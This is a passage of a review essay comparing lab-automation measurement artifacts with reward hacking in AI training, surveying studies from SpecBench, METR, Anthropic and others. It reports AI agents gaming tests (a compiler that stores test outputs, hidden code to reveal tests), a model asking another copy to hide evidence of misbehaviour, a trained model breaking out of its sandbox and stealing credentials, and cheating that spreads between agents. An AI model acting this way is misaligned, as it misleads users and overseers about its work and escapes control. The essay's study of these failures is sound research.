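In reinforcement-learning experiments from early 2022, researchers trained agents on flawed rewards and varied the size of the model, how finely it could control its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some environments, agents above a certain level of capability behaved differently from weaker ones, and the true reward dropped sharply. If laboratory optimizers behave the same way, a weaker optimizer's clean record is a poor guide to what will happen after an upgrade.

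*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from later that year, found smoother curves and no such effect of model size. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against the imitations and tracked the large model's score as the true value. It rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the gain in true value followed

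d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The distance d measures how far picking the best of n answers moves the results away from the model's ordinary output, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Because d grows very slowly with n, the gain declines slowly as n increases. If it peaked at 100 answers, it would disappear only at about 5 million. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on searches of up to 60,000.

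They also compared language models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with. But its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the imitation's score and the true score was nearly the same for both models. The researchers had expected the larger model to over-optimize faster. In the best-of-n version, however, both models used the same scorer and procedure, so the larger model gave better answers without searching any harder.

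Recent coding agents give the clearest evidence against a simple link between capability and reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as real users would. The paper measures reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse than stronger ones on the hidden tests, so their gaps were larger, though even the strongest models had some gap.

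However, the gap can arise because a model took a shortcut or because it could not make the features work together, which also causes it to fail hidden tests. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query and passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. The larger gaps of weaker models are therefore weak evidence about which models look for shortcuts. In either case, a user who relied on the visible score would be misled.

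In one case, choosing by score favoured a shortcut. The task was to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions that a computer can run. An early version in the search was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Another version ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored their outputs in a table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it. The agent could do this partly because it had access to a working compiler, so the shortcut depended on the actions available to the agent as well as on its skill.

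The typical gap stayed above zero as the search went on, and the worst gaps often grew. The effect of the search method varied by agent. Codex had its largest gap with a method that keeps the best-scoring version so far, and its best hidden score with a method that explores several branches. OpenCode had its largest gap with the branching method. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three methods that Zhao and colleagues tried.

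A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much exploits can distort a measurement of capability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the time humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts that exploited faults in the test or broke its rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
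|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would later face. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

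GPT-5.6 cheated the most but was not clearly the most capable model, so the result doesn't show that cheating rises steadily with capability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate of the model's capability about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR suggests that a model's tendencies, the prompts and the wording of the tasks all affect how often it cheats.

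### When the agent recognises the artifact

A capable agent may also recognise an artifact and report it, as in the solar-panel study. Before the search began, Antigravity found several small errors in the original simulator, including one in how it handled reflected light. Later it identified the floating panels and wrote code to exclude them. A simple genetic algorithm could have found the same faults, but it could not have explained them or repaired the simulator. In the dye laboratory, the Claude agent checked for drift several times without being told to, and such a check could expose a slowly changing instrument.

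The division of labour in the solar-panel study probably helped. ERA proposed structures and worked to raise the score, while Antigravity worked with a human expert to find faults in them. The study therefore shows that a capable system can catch artifacts when that is its job, but not that an agent rewarded for a high score would report the fault that produced it. METR's evaluation is less encouraging, because the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

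Recognition would also have to be quite reliable to make up for a faster search. A random search of 100 candidates has a 9.5 per cent chance of hitting the artifact that fills 0.1 per cent of the space. If a guided agent is almost certain to reach the same artifact within 100 trials, it has to recognise it about nine times in ten just to match that risk. (The guided agent will usually find better materials too, so a laboratory might reasonably accept more risk.)

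### When the claim holds

A search that tests more candidates is more likely to include an artifact, whether or not the readings around it are also high. Making better use of each result helps the search reach an artifact only if readings rise toward it. Even then, the slope must be wide enough, or the search must restart often enough, for the search to find that slope among those that lead to real improvements. A wider range of actions leads to exploitation sooner when the new actions can affect the instrument or exploit something the score leaves out.

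The artifact must also score higher than the best real candidate the search can find. Otherwise a stronger search may reach the artifact early and then move on to a real candidate that scores higher. The floating solar panels met this condition, scoring about 4 against 2.3 for the best valid structure.

In colour matching, nothing can score higher than a perfect match, so a false match can at best tie with a true one. The outcome then depends on when the laboratory stops searching. If it accepts the first mixture that matches within the measuring instrument's accuracy, a faster search just reaches that match sooner, whether it is true or false. If it keeps searching, it can collect several matches and compare them by eye or with another instrument, and a stronger search gives it more to compare.

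## How far the laboratory resembles reward hacking in trained AI systems

A laboratory search and the training of an AI system both optimise a score that stands in for something else. If the two work alike, each part of the laboratory has a counterpart in training, and the behaviour of one should help predict the behaviour of the other. The instrument corresponds to the grader, the program or model that scores an AI system's work.

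| Laboratory | AI training | Prediction for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental conditions | The model's behaviour | Exploits appear in unusual behaviour that nobody tried on the grader |
| Instrument and its software | Reward model or other grader | Training settles on errors that recur, more than on lucky scores |
| Number of experiments | Amount of optimization | The score can keep rising after true performance has peaked |
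| Independent measurement | Human judgement of the real goal | A check kept out of training reveals the gap |

Experiments on AI systems support much of this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found the rise and fall in true performance, and Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests exposed the compiler that only looked up stored answers. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) gives an example that fits the first two rows. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests, learned to replace the program that runs its commands with a dummy that always reports success. This trick works every time, and few people designing a test would think to check for it.

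The table leaves out what happens to the optimizer once the search is over.

### What training leaves behind

A dye campaign produces a recipe and a record of results, and a new target requires a new search. Training, by contrast, changes the model itself, so if the grader rewards an exploit, the model that learned it is then used for other work.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic tested how far such learning spreads. The researchers took coding tasks from the company's real training process, left known loopholes in them, and told the models about the loopholes through prompts or through synthetic documents added to the training data. The models learned to cheat and, as Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and undermine oversight, though the training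 had rewarded none of this. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

The most reliable remedy was to describe reward hacking as acceptable in the training prompt. The models still cheated on the tests, but they mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail and a cheat would pass. The model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. By the end, the runs that learned to cheat were cheating on nearly every problem. Across ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, these runs averaged between 0.25 and 0.36.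 Runs with the permissive prompt scored about the same as runs that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour.

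The same exploit, earning the same reward, can affect a language model's behavior elsewhere in different ways, depending on what the model associates with the exploit. An ordinary laboratory optimizer has no equivalent of this effect. Bayesian optimization treats a recipe that exploits glare on the camera as a set of volumes with a high score, and the reason for the score does not affect what the optimizer does next.

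Other attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested four open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but the misalignment was inconsistent. In the runs that learned to cheat from synthetic documents alone, the overall misalignment rate was 6 to 13 per cent. Much of that came from one scenario in which an AI trading assistant can frame a colleague to gain a larger role, which one model did 65 per cent of the time. The documents alone also raised the misalignment rate of two models before any reward hacking, so the cheating may not have caused all of the misalignment.

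Yudelson and Ivanov's two models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, found the loopholes themselves, without such documents or any hints, and then cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks too. But training made essentially no difference on six of Anthropic's misalignment tests. Scores stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Wider misbehaviour did not appear even when the models learned to ignore a prompt calling reward hacking "unsafe and completely unacceptable". Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks but acquired only a slight drive to use them. They add that nearly all their tasks involved software and that longer training might have changed the result. One commenter on their post says that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way failed and went unpublished, which would make the published evidence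 for the effect look stronger than it is.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier paper from OpenAI, found intermediate results in versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to reward hack. Both models were more likely to deceive users about tools and to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on the main test of misalignment.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for a habit of exploiting graders than for generally worse behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested models' ability to find exploits separately from their tendency to use them. After training on examples of some exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 per cent of 13 new types when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about a quarter of cases and Qwen in fewer than one in twenty.

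A habit that depends on a grader can still do serious harm. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It had never made an unauthorized attack before this training. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no harmful act would earn a high score. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of sabotaging research. They call reward hacking in training a "plausible risk factor" for recent real incidents, and a simulation can't support a much stronger claim.

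An exploit can also persist without any change to the model. Wahi describes a system that repeatedly revised its own standing instructions to improve a score. One revision adopted the vocabulary that the judging model preferred, and the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but its precision in identifying defects did not change. Such instructions apply to every later task, although people can read and undo them. Similarly, if a laboratory agent that keeps notes between campaigns recorded that a certain additive raises absorbance, it could produce the same cloudy wells in its next campaign, even with a different dye.

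### Robots with faulty sensors

A trained system whose reward comes from a faulty sensor falls between the laboratory and the language model. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built two such cases in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, using simulated robots that earn reward for running forwards.

The four-legged robot represents a machine that estimates its speed with accelerometers. Hard footfalls can push accelerometers beyond their range and inflate the estimate. The simulation adds a bonus to the reward whenever the contact force exceeds 400 and the speed exceeds 3.5, in the simulator's units. The bonus is ten times the force, so it is always above 4,000, while running at that speed normally earns a few points per step. The second robot represents a machine that estimates its speed by using a downward-facing sensor to track the movement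 of the ground. The sensor becomes unreliable when it gets too close to the ground. That robot receives a bonus when its front end dips low enough while its speed is above 6.

Random movement almost never triggers either fault, because the robot has to run fast first. This is extremal failure in a system that learns, because training makes the robot competent enough to reach the conditions where the sensor is wrong. Over a million training steps, a standard learning algorithm learned to pursue the bonuses. The four-legged robot ended up performing worse than one trained without the bonus, perhaps because a gait aimed at hard impacts is unstable.

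Opryshko and colleagues also replaced the faulty reward with a learned one. They fitted a model to rewards recorded during random movement, froze it, and trained the robots to maximize its predictions. The recordings contained almost no bonuses, so the model hardly learned about them, and on average the robots did about as well as with the true reward. But in one of ten runs, the four-legged robot exploited errors in the learned model instead. The predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while the robot's real performance collapsed. The same robot and learning algorithm could therefore exploit either kind of error, although the sensor's fault occurred at a fixed physical threshold and the learned model could be wrong wherever it had little data.

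The robot experiment is good evidence that training can find sensor artifacts, but its sensor faults are simplified. A real accelerometer pushed past its range usually sticks at its maximum reading, and the inflated speed comes from the software that processes its signal. The researchers instead programmed the bonus directly and made it enormous. Each robot also had only one task, so the experiment could not show whether an exploit learned with one sensor would carry over to another.

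### Scale, sources of error and access to the truth

Most of the laboratory campaigns described so far ran tens or hundreds of experiments, while even a small simulated robot trained for a million steps. If an artifact fills one-millionth of the search space, a random search has about a 0.01 per cent chance of hitting it in 128 recipes and about a 63 per cent chance in a million trials.

Some laboratories are closing this gap. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) describes a project in which an OpenAI agent, connected to the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, ran more than 36,000 reactions to make protein more cheaply. With that many reactions, the chance is 3.5 per cent. Recursion, a drug-discovery company, can run up to 2.2 million experiments in a week, which would raise the chance to 89 per cent. However, Recursion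 mainly screens cells and does not use all those experiments to optimise one score.

Sample counts exaggerate the difference in another way. Jose and Stastny's models learned to cheat within 24 training steps of four problems each. Even with several attempts per problem, this is closer to a laboratory campaign than to a million trials. The models learned quickly because the prompt described the exploits, so how easily an optimizer can find an artifact may matter more than how many trials it gets.

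The contrast between physics and learned graders is also imperfect, because in many of these experiments the grader was an ordinary program that ran tests, and the model cheated by interfering with it. The nearest laboratory equivalent is an optimizer that controls the camera's exposure, which a laboratory can prevent by restricting the settings the optimizer can change. It is harder to stop a model from exploiting faults in a grader learned from human preferences, since they may occur on any kind of input that was rare in the grader's training examples.

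The two cases differ more clearly in how they can be repaired. If researchers find glare on a laboratory's camera, they can move the lamp, discard the affected readings and run the search again. Repairing a grader removes the exploit from future training, but doesn't remove what the model has already learned from the exploit.

The laboratory's largest advantage is that researchers can check whether a measurement is true. A chemist who doubts a yield can use a mass spectrometer. Hidden tests can provide a similar check on a programming task, but no instrument measures what a person would have wanted. Jose and Stastny used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run and judge their misalignment tests, and such judges also make errors. Golechha and colleagues had to correct earlier versions of the tests because they counted gibberish or simple confusion as misalignment. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary behavioural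 tests barely distinguished their model from an aligned one, although it attacked outside systems when placed in a suitable simulation.

Opryshko and colleagues designed a safeguard that responds to a surprising reward by forecasting how the system would behave with and without learning from it. The safeguard rejects the new experience if learning from it would lead to worse behaviour by the system's current estimates. It worked well for the simulated running robots, but training took three to four times as long. In another simulated task, which has no good reference, an agent waters tomatoes and can put a bucket over its head that makes every plant look watered. The safeguard worked there only when the researchers supplied a model of the garden whose estimates the bucket could not distort, which corresponds to supplying a second instrument in the laboratory.

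### Whether nature can be gamed

Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who founded Periodic Labs to train language models with results from automated laboratories, argued in *Building an AI Physicist* (2025), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, that physical experiments avoid much of the problem of reward hacking. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Fedus said that "nature is our RL [reinforcement learning] environment". He contrasted this with the original ChatGPT, whose reward came from a model of human preferences that could not detect whether an answer was mathematically correct. Cubuk said that measured properties such as strength and toughness give a signal that is "hard to hack".

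Their investor, a16z, is less careful, stating in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that when you predict a material's properties and then make it, "you know definitively whether you were right".

In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*, Pandey describes how Periodic Labs might use such a reward to train a model to find superconductors, which carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. The company could reward the model for higher critical temperatures. Pandey describes the goal as a version of LK-99 that works. A South Korean team announced this material in 2023 as a superconductor above room temperature, partly because its resistance dropped sharply near 105 °C (378 kelvin). Other laboratories traced the drop to copper sulphide, an impurity whose crystal structure changes at about that temperature.

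A reward based on the temperature of the drop in resistance would have scored LK-99 as a superconductor at 378 kelvin, while Cubuk puts the record at ordinary pressure at about 135 kelvin. The drop was a real physical effect, and the mistake was to infer superconductivity from it. Nature determines how a material behaves, but a reward also depends on an instrument, software and a scoring rule, and each of these can be wrong. The evolved radios were an earlier example of this problem, since their scores came from real voltages on a physical circuit board.

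A lab may also make a sample without establishing what it is. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Scientific American notes that the paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Fedus cites a physical property whose published values span many orders of magnitude as a reason to run new experiments, but the spread also shows how far measurements of the same property can disagree.

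An accurate observation can even count against a correct theory. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Dwarkesh gives the example of ancient Greeks who rejected the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun because the stars showed no parallax, the slight apparent shift that the Earth's movement should cause. The shift exists but was too small to measure until 1838. A reward for agreeing with the best available measurements would have favoured the wrong theory for about two thousand years.

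There is still much truth in Cubuk's claim. A material's properties don't depend on how confidently or persuasively a model describes them. Real experiments also correct errors in simulations. Brenner and colleagues' floating solar panels scored well in software, but nobody could have built them. A false laboratory result usually has a physical cause that researchers can find by measuring the sample another way. For superconductors, a second test could check whether the material expels magnetic fields, which copper sulphide does not do in the way a superconductor would.

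The advantage depends on someone making that second measurement before the reward reaches the model. If a model had been rewarded during training for LK-99's apparent critical temperature of 378 kelvin, it would have become more likely to propose materials with similar impurities, and perhaps to look for other ways to make resistance drop. Its developers could correct the temperature afterwards, but they would still have to find out what else the model had learned from the error. None of the training experiments described here used readings from real instruments, so it is unknown how far such a habit would spread.

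## When the system that runs the experiment also judges it

A second measurement catches an artifact only if someone interprets it correctly. Every laboratory result depends on three roles: choosing the experiment, measuring the outcome, and deciding what the measurement shows. In the dye laboratory, the optimizer chose the volumes, the plate reader measured the absorbance, and a formula the researchers had fixed beforehand compared the absorbance with the target. *OPERA* also used separate software, rather than its agents, to calculate every score, but other systems combine these roles.

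Measuring and judging can go wrong separately. A plate reader may correctly measure how much light a cloudy well blocks, and a chemist or program may still wrongly conclude that the well contains strong dye. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, separates obtaining a result from deciding what claim it supports. On this view, a successful run in a self-driving lab supports the claim that the lab made its targets, as judged by stated criteria, but doesn't automatically support the claim that the targets are new.

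### What a separate judge adds

Suppose a system misunderstands the chemistry in 10 per cent of the experiments it plans, and a separate judge misses 10 per cent of the resulting mistakes. About 1 per cent of experiments then end in an undetected mistake. If the system judges its own results, the misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also hide it, and the figure can rise towards 10 per cent. Asking the system to check again may change little, because it could repeat the same misunderstanding.

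A separate judge can still make the same errors as the system that chooses the experiments, especially if both are copies of one language model. But when the two have different weaknesses, they will sometimes disagree, which gives researchers a reason to look more closely.

The judge often also decides when the search stops. A laboratory that tries recipes until the judge reports success will try again after a wrong rejection but stop after a wrong acceptance. Suppose a target compound is impossible to make and the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of failed samples. If these errors are independent, the chance of a false success is 5 per cent after one recipe and 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent, after six. The chance rises this way even if the recipes are chosen at random.

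### How the A-Lab identified its compounds

The A-Lab used software to judge its products and chose further experiments based on the results. Its claims of new materials later needed a correction. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave the lab 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. As far as they knew, 52 of these had never been reported as made.

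For each target, one model proposed up to five recipes based on published syntheses of similar materials, and another model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the starting powders, heated them in a furnace, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction.

The atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers, which reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. A plot of intensity against angle therefore has a series of peaks. Their positions depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. A powder that contains several crystalline compounds, or phases, produces the peaks of all of them, so the software must identify which mixture would give that pattern.

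The A-Lab did this in two steps. Machine-learning models trained on known crystal structures estimated which phases were present. The team had no measured patterns for the targets, so it simulated those patterns from calculated structures, with a correction for errors in the calculations. An automated Rietveld refinement then checked the models' estimate. It calculates the whole pattern a proposed mixture should produce, and adjusts the amount of each phase, the dimensions of the crystals and other values until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. The fitted amounts give each phase's share of the weight.

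If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counted it as made. If the first recipes failed, an algorithm called ARROWS³ proposed others until one succeeded or the options ran out. The laboratory tested 355 recipes, about six per target.

The verdicts also influenced which recipes the algorithm tried. ARROWS³ favours routes whose intermediate phases still have plenty of energy to release when they form the target. For one calcium iron phosphate, it avoided two intermediates that had almost none left and found a route through a third, which raised the yield by about 70 per cent. The A-Lab also recorded which pairs of phases reacted and used the record to predict the products of untested recipes. It didn't test a recipe at higher temperatures if the recipe led to intermediates that had already been observed. This can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80 per cent,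 but a misidentified intermediate could rule out a good, untested recipe.

### What the A-Lab had made

Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days and described the compounds as novel. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluding that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, not the ordered ones the calculations had predicted. According to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*, a preprint of the critique described "systematic errors all the way through", in both the computational and experimental work.

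In an ordered crystal, each element has its own set of positions, while in a compositionally disordered one, two or more elements share the same positions at random. Calculations usually require a definite atom in each position, so they tend to predict ordered structures, but the atoms may mix in a hot furnace. Often the only sign of order in an X-ray pattern is a few extra weak peaks, which can be almost invisible when the elements have similar numbers of electrons, as manganese (25) and iron (26) do.

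*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) notes that powder X-ray data can show whether a structure is ordered or disordered only if someone fits both models. A program that tries only the ordered model may get a good fit without testing for disorder. The paper also warns that a compound missing from the main database of inorganic crystals may still have appeared in the literature, so a database search cannot establish that it is new.

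The A-Lab relied on calculated structures both to choose targets and to simulate the patterns its software used to recognise them. Wrongly assuming that a structure was ordered could therefore affect both steps.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in 2026 with *Author Correction*, in which they explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". They also removed one compound they had mistakenly included in the training data, leaving 40 reported successes. They then re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 compounds and judged the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent, down from the original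 71 per cent.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the critique. If two-thirds of the products were disordered, the software was wrong about the structure of more than 20 compounds, not just four. The number of errors depends partly on whether a disordered version counts as the target. The re-analysis also reinterpreted the original X-ray patterns without new measurements, so it could correct a bad fit but could not distinguish structures whose X-ray patterns look the same. Neutron diffraction could distinguish some of them, because manganese and iron scatter neutrons very differently. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends such independent tests, with separate counts of attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed phases.

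The A-Lab's software misidentified compounds, but there is no evidence that its optimizer steered experiments toward those errors. Of the 41 reported successes, 35 came from the initial recipes, which the models based on published syntheses rather than the A-Lab's own X-ray results. Feedback from those results can account for at most the other six. Demonstrating measurement exploitation would require showing that recipes chosen with feedback led to false identifications more often than the initial ones did.

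Other groups now test the alternatives more directly. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a study of 240 syntheses, software fitted the X-ray patterns and a diffraction specialist then checked every result. The checks included comparisons with fits that used other phases. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) compares fits with and without the target. For an oxide of yttrium, manganese and iron, including the target accounted for several peaks that the other phases did not. That is better evidence than a closer overall fit, because adding almost any phase gives the software more freedom to match the pattern.

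### Agents that judge their own computer experiments

Self-judgement is easier to study in computational research, because researchers can plant a fault and know the right answer. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to build models that predict a number or a category from 50 measurements. The agents could repeatedly check their score on a public test set. The researchers also scored each final model on data the agents never saw.

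They planted a different shortcut in each of three tasks. In the first, the samples came from a limited number of sources, such as users or devices, and the value to predict was

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise.

An agent can learn how the 50 measurements x affect the result, but the offset bₑ is specific to each source and unrelated to x. The training and public test data came from the same sources, so an agent could estimate a source's offset by averaging earlier results from that source. This does not work on the hidden data, which came from new sources. A laboratory model could make a similar mistake if it learned which batch a sample came from instead of how the sample's composition affects its strength.

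In the second task, the training data contained near-copies of the public test samples, with the same answers. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so a model could beat 50 per cent only by luck or by fitting the public answers.

Overall, 57.1 per cent of the judgements classified the agent's final solution as reward hacking. The rates were 82.5 per cent with shared sources, 72.5 per cent with near-copies and 16.3 per cent with coin flips, so the average depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1 per cent, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8 per cent. However, more than half of Kimi K2.5's runs had no logged experiments, and its rate in the runs with logged experiments was 46.8 per cent.

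In half of the runs, the instructions called only for the best public score, so using the shortcut was arguably a reasonable reading of them. In the other half, the instructions warned against such shortcuts, which makes that reading much less reasonable. With the warning, the average rate of shortcut use fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, dropping from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used the shortcuts somewhat more often.

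In a further test, Prasad and colleagues asked the agent to label each experiment as valid or invalid and give a short reason. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the reward-hacking rate was 55.6 per cent without this step (63 runs) and 56.3 per cent with it (71 runs). With so few runs, the comparison could have missed a reduction of 10 percentage points or more, but it rules out the large improvement that preliminary trials had suggested.

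The agents usually knew about the problem. In runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in at least 88 per cent of cases. Shared blind spots therefore explain only part of the difficulty with self-judgement. An agent may recognise that a result is invalid and still submit it because it has the best score.

The outside judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also language models, but they had no score to maximize and could see the results on the hidden data. They agreed with each other 93.6 per cent of the time. Using another model as judge, from a family with no agent in the study, produced a similar overall rate of reward hacking, 59.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of reward hacking as an agent, but it seems to have been a fairly reliable judge when given a different job and more information.

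More open-ended research has no hidden answer to check against, so people who know the subject have to judge it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and authors may be hard to satisfy on their own questions, but the cases show that an agent can complete the experiments without producing research that a specialist accepts.

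### When the optimizer can rewrite the judge

A separate judge helps less if the optimizer can change it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions and kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference scores.

One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the surrounding software recorded a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder.

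A constant score can have a lower average error than a judge that ranks programs perfectly. Suppose reviewers give four programs scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but is off by 1 each time. Giving every program a 3 doesn't distinguish better programs from worse ones, yet it is off by only 0.5 on average.

Even among the judges that still gave ratings, agreement with the reference scores fell from 80 per cent on the examples used for tuning to 51.9 per cent on the full suite. Senior engineers provided the reference scores for 15 of the 54 software directories. A model that came within 0.3 points of their scores on average rated the other 39, so for most of the suite the figure measures how well one model agrees with another.

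The reference answers can also be wrong. In a legal task, the optimizer deleted correct rules to make its answers match a corrupted label. The A-Lab faced a similar risk, because a correct analysis would count as a failed synthesis if the target's calculated structure was wrong.

Wahi's solution is to divide the work. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change and a third grades the draft, but only a coordinating agent can run the tests or apply the change. Fixed checks can reject a draft even if the grading model approves it. The tests also include cases that no system can pass honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. A laboratory could run a similar test by having its software look for a compound that cannot be in the sample.

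The drafting and grading roles are not completely separate. When the grader rejects a draft, the drafting model retains the objections, and after several attempts it may learn to pass the grader's check without fixing the problem. Wahi reports experience from running these systems, with 9 to 100 cases per task and a single family of models. That is good evidence that the failures occur, but it doesn't measure how much separating the roles reduces them.

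### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents that work in teams can also learn from one another's accepted results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments to test this, with 20,111 agents in total. As in Jose and Stastny's experiments, each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the fault.

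In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled each submission as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed, so with the faulty test it accepted cheats and rejected correct work. The main results below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
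|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could read it, and about a third of them then cheated. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance.

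A cheat in the record shows an agent a method that works, and the accepted label seems to act as permission. Vaid found evidence for both effects. Many agents copied cheats labelled as rejected, which suggests that the method matters. Among agents who had seen no cheat but were told in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In the comparison group, which had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

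Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation; 70 per cent did so, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if the first agent had started with an empty record, so the notes passed on little of the effect.

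Several other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start on its own.

### What laboratory agents leave to people

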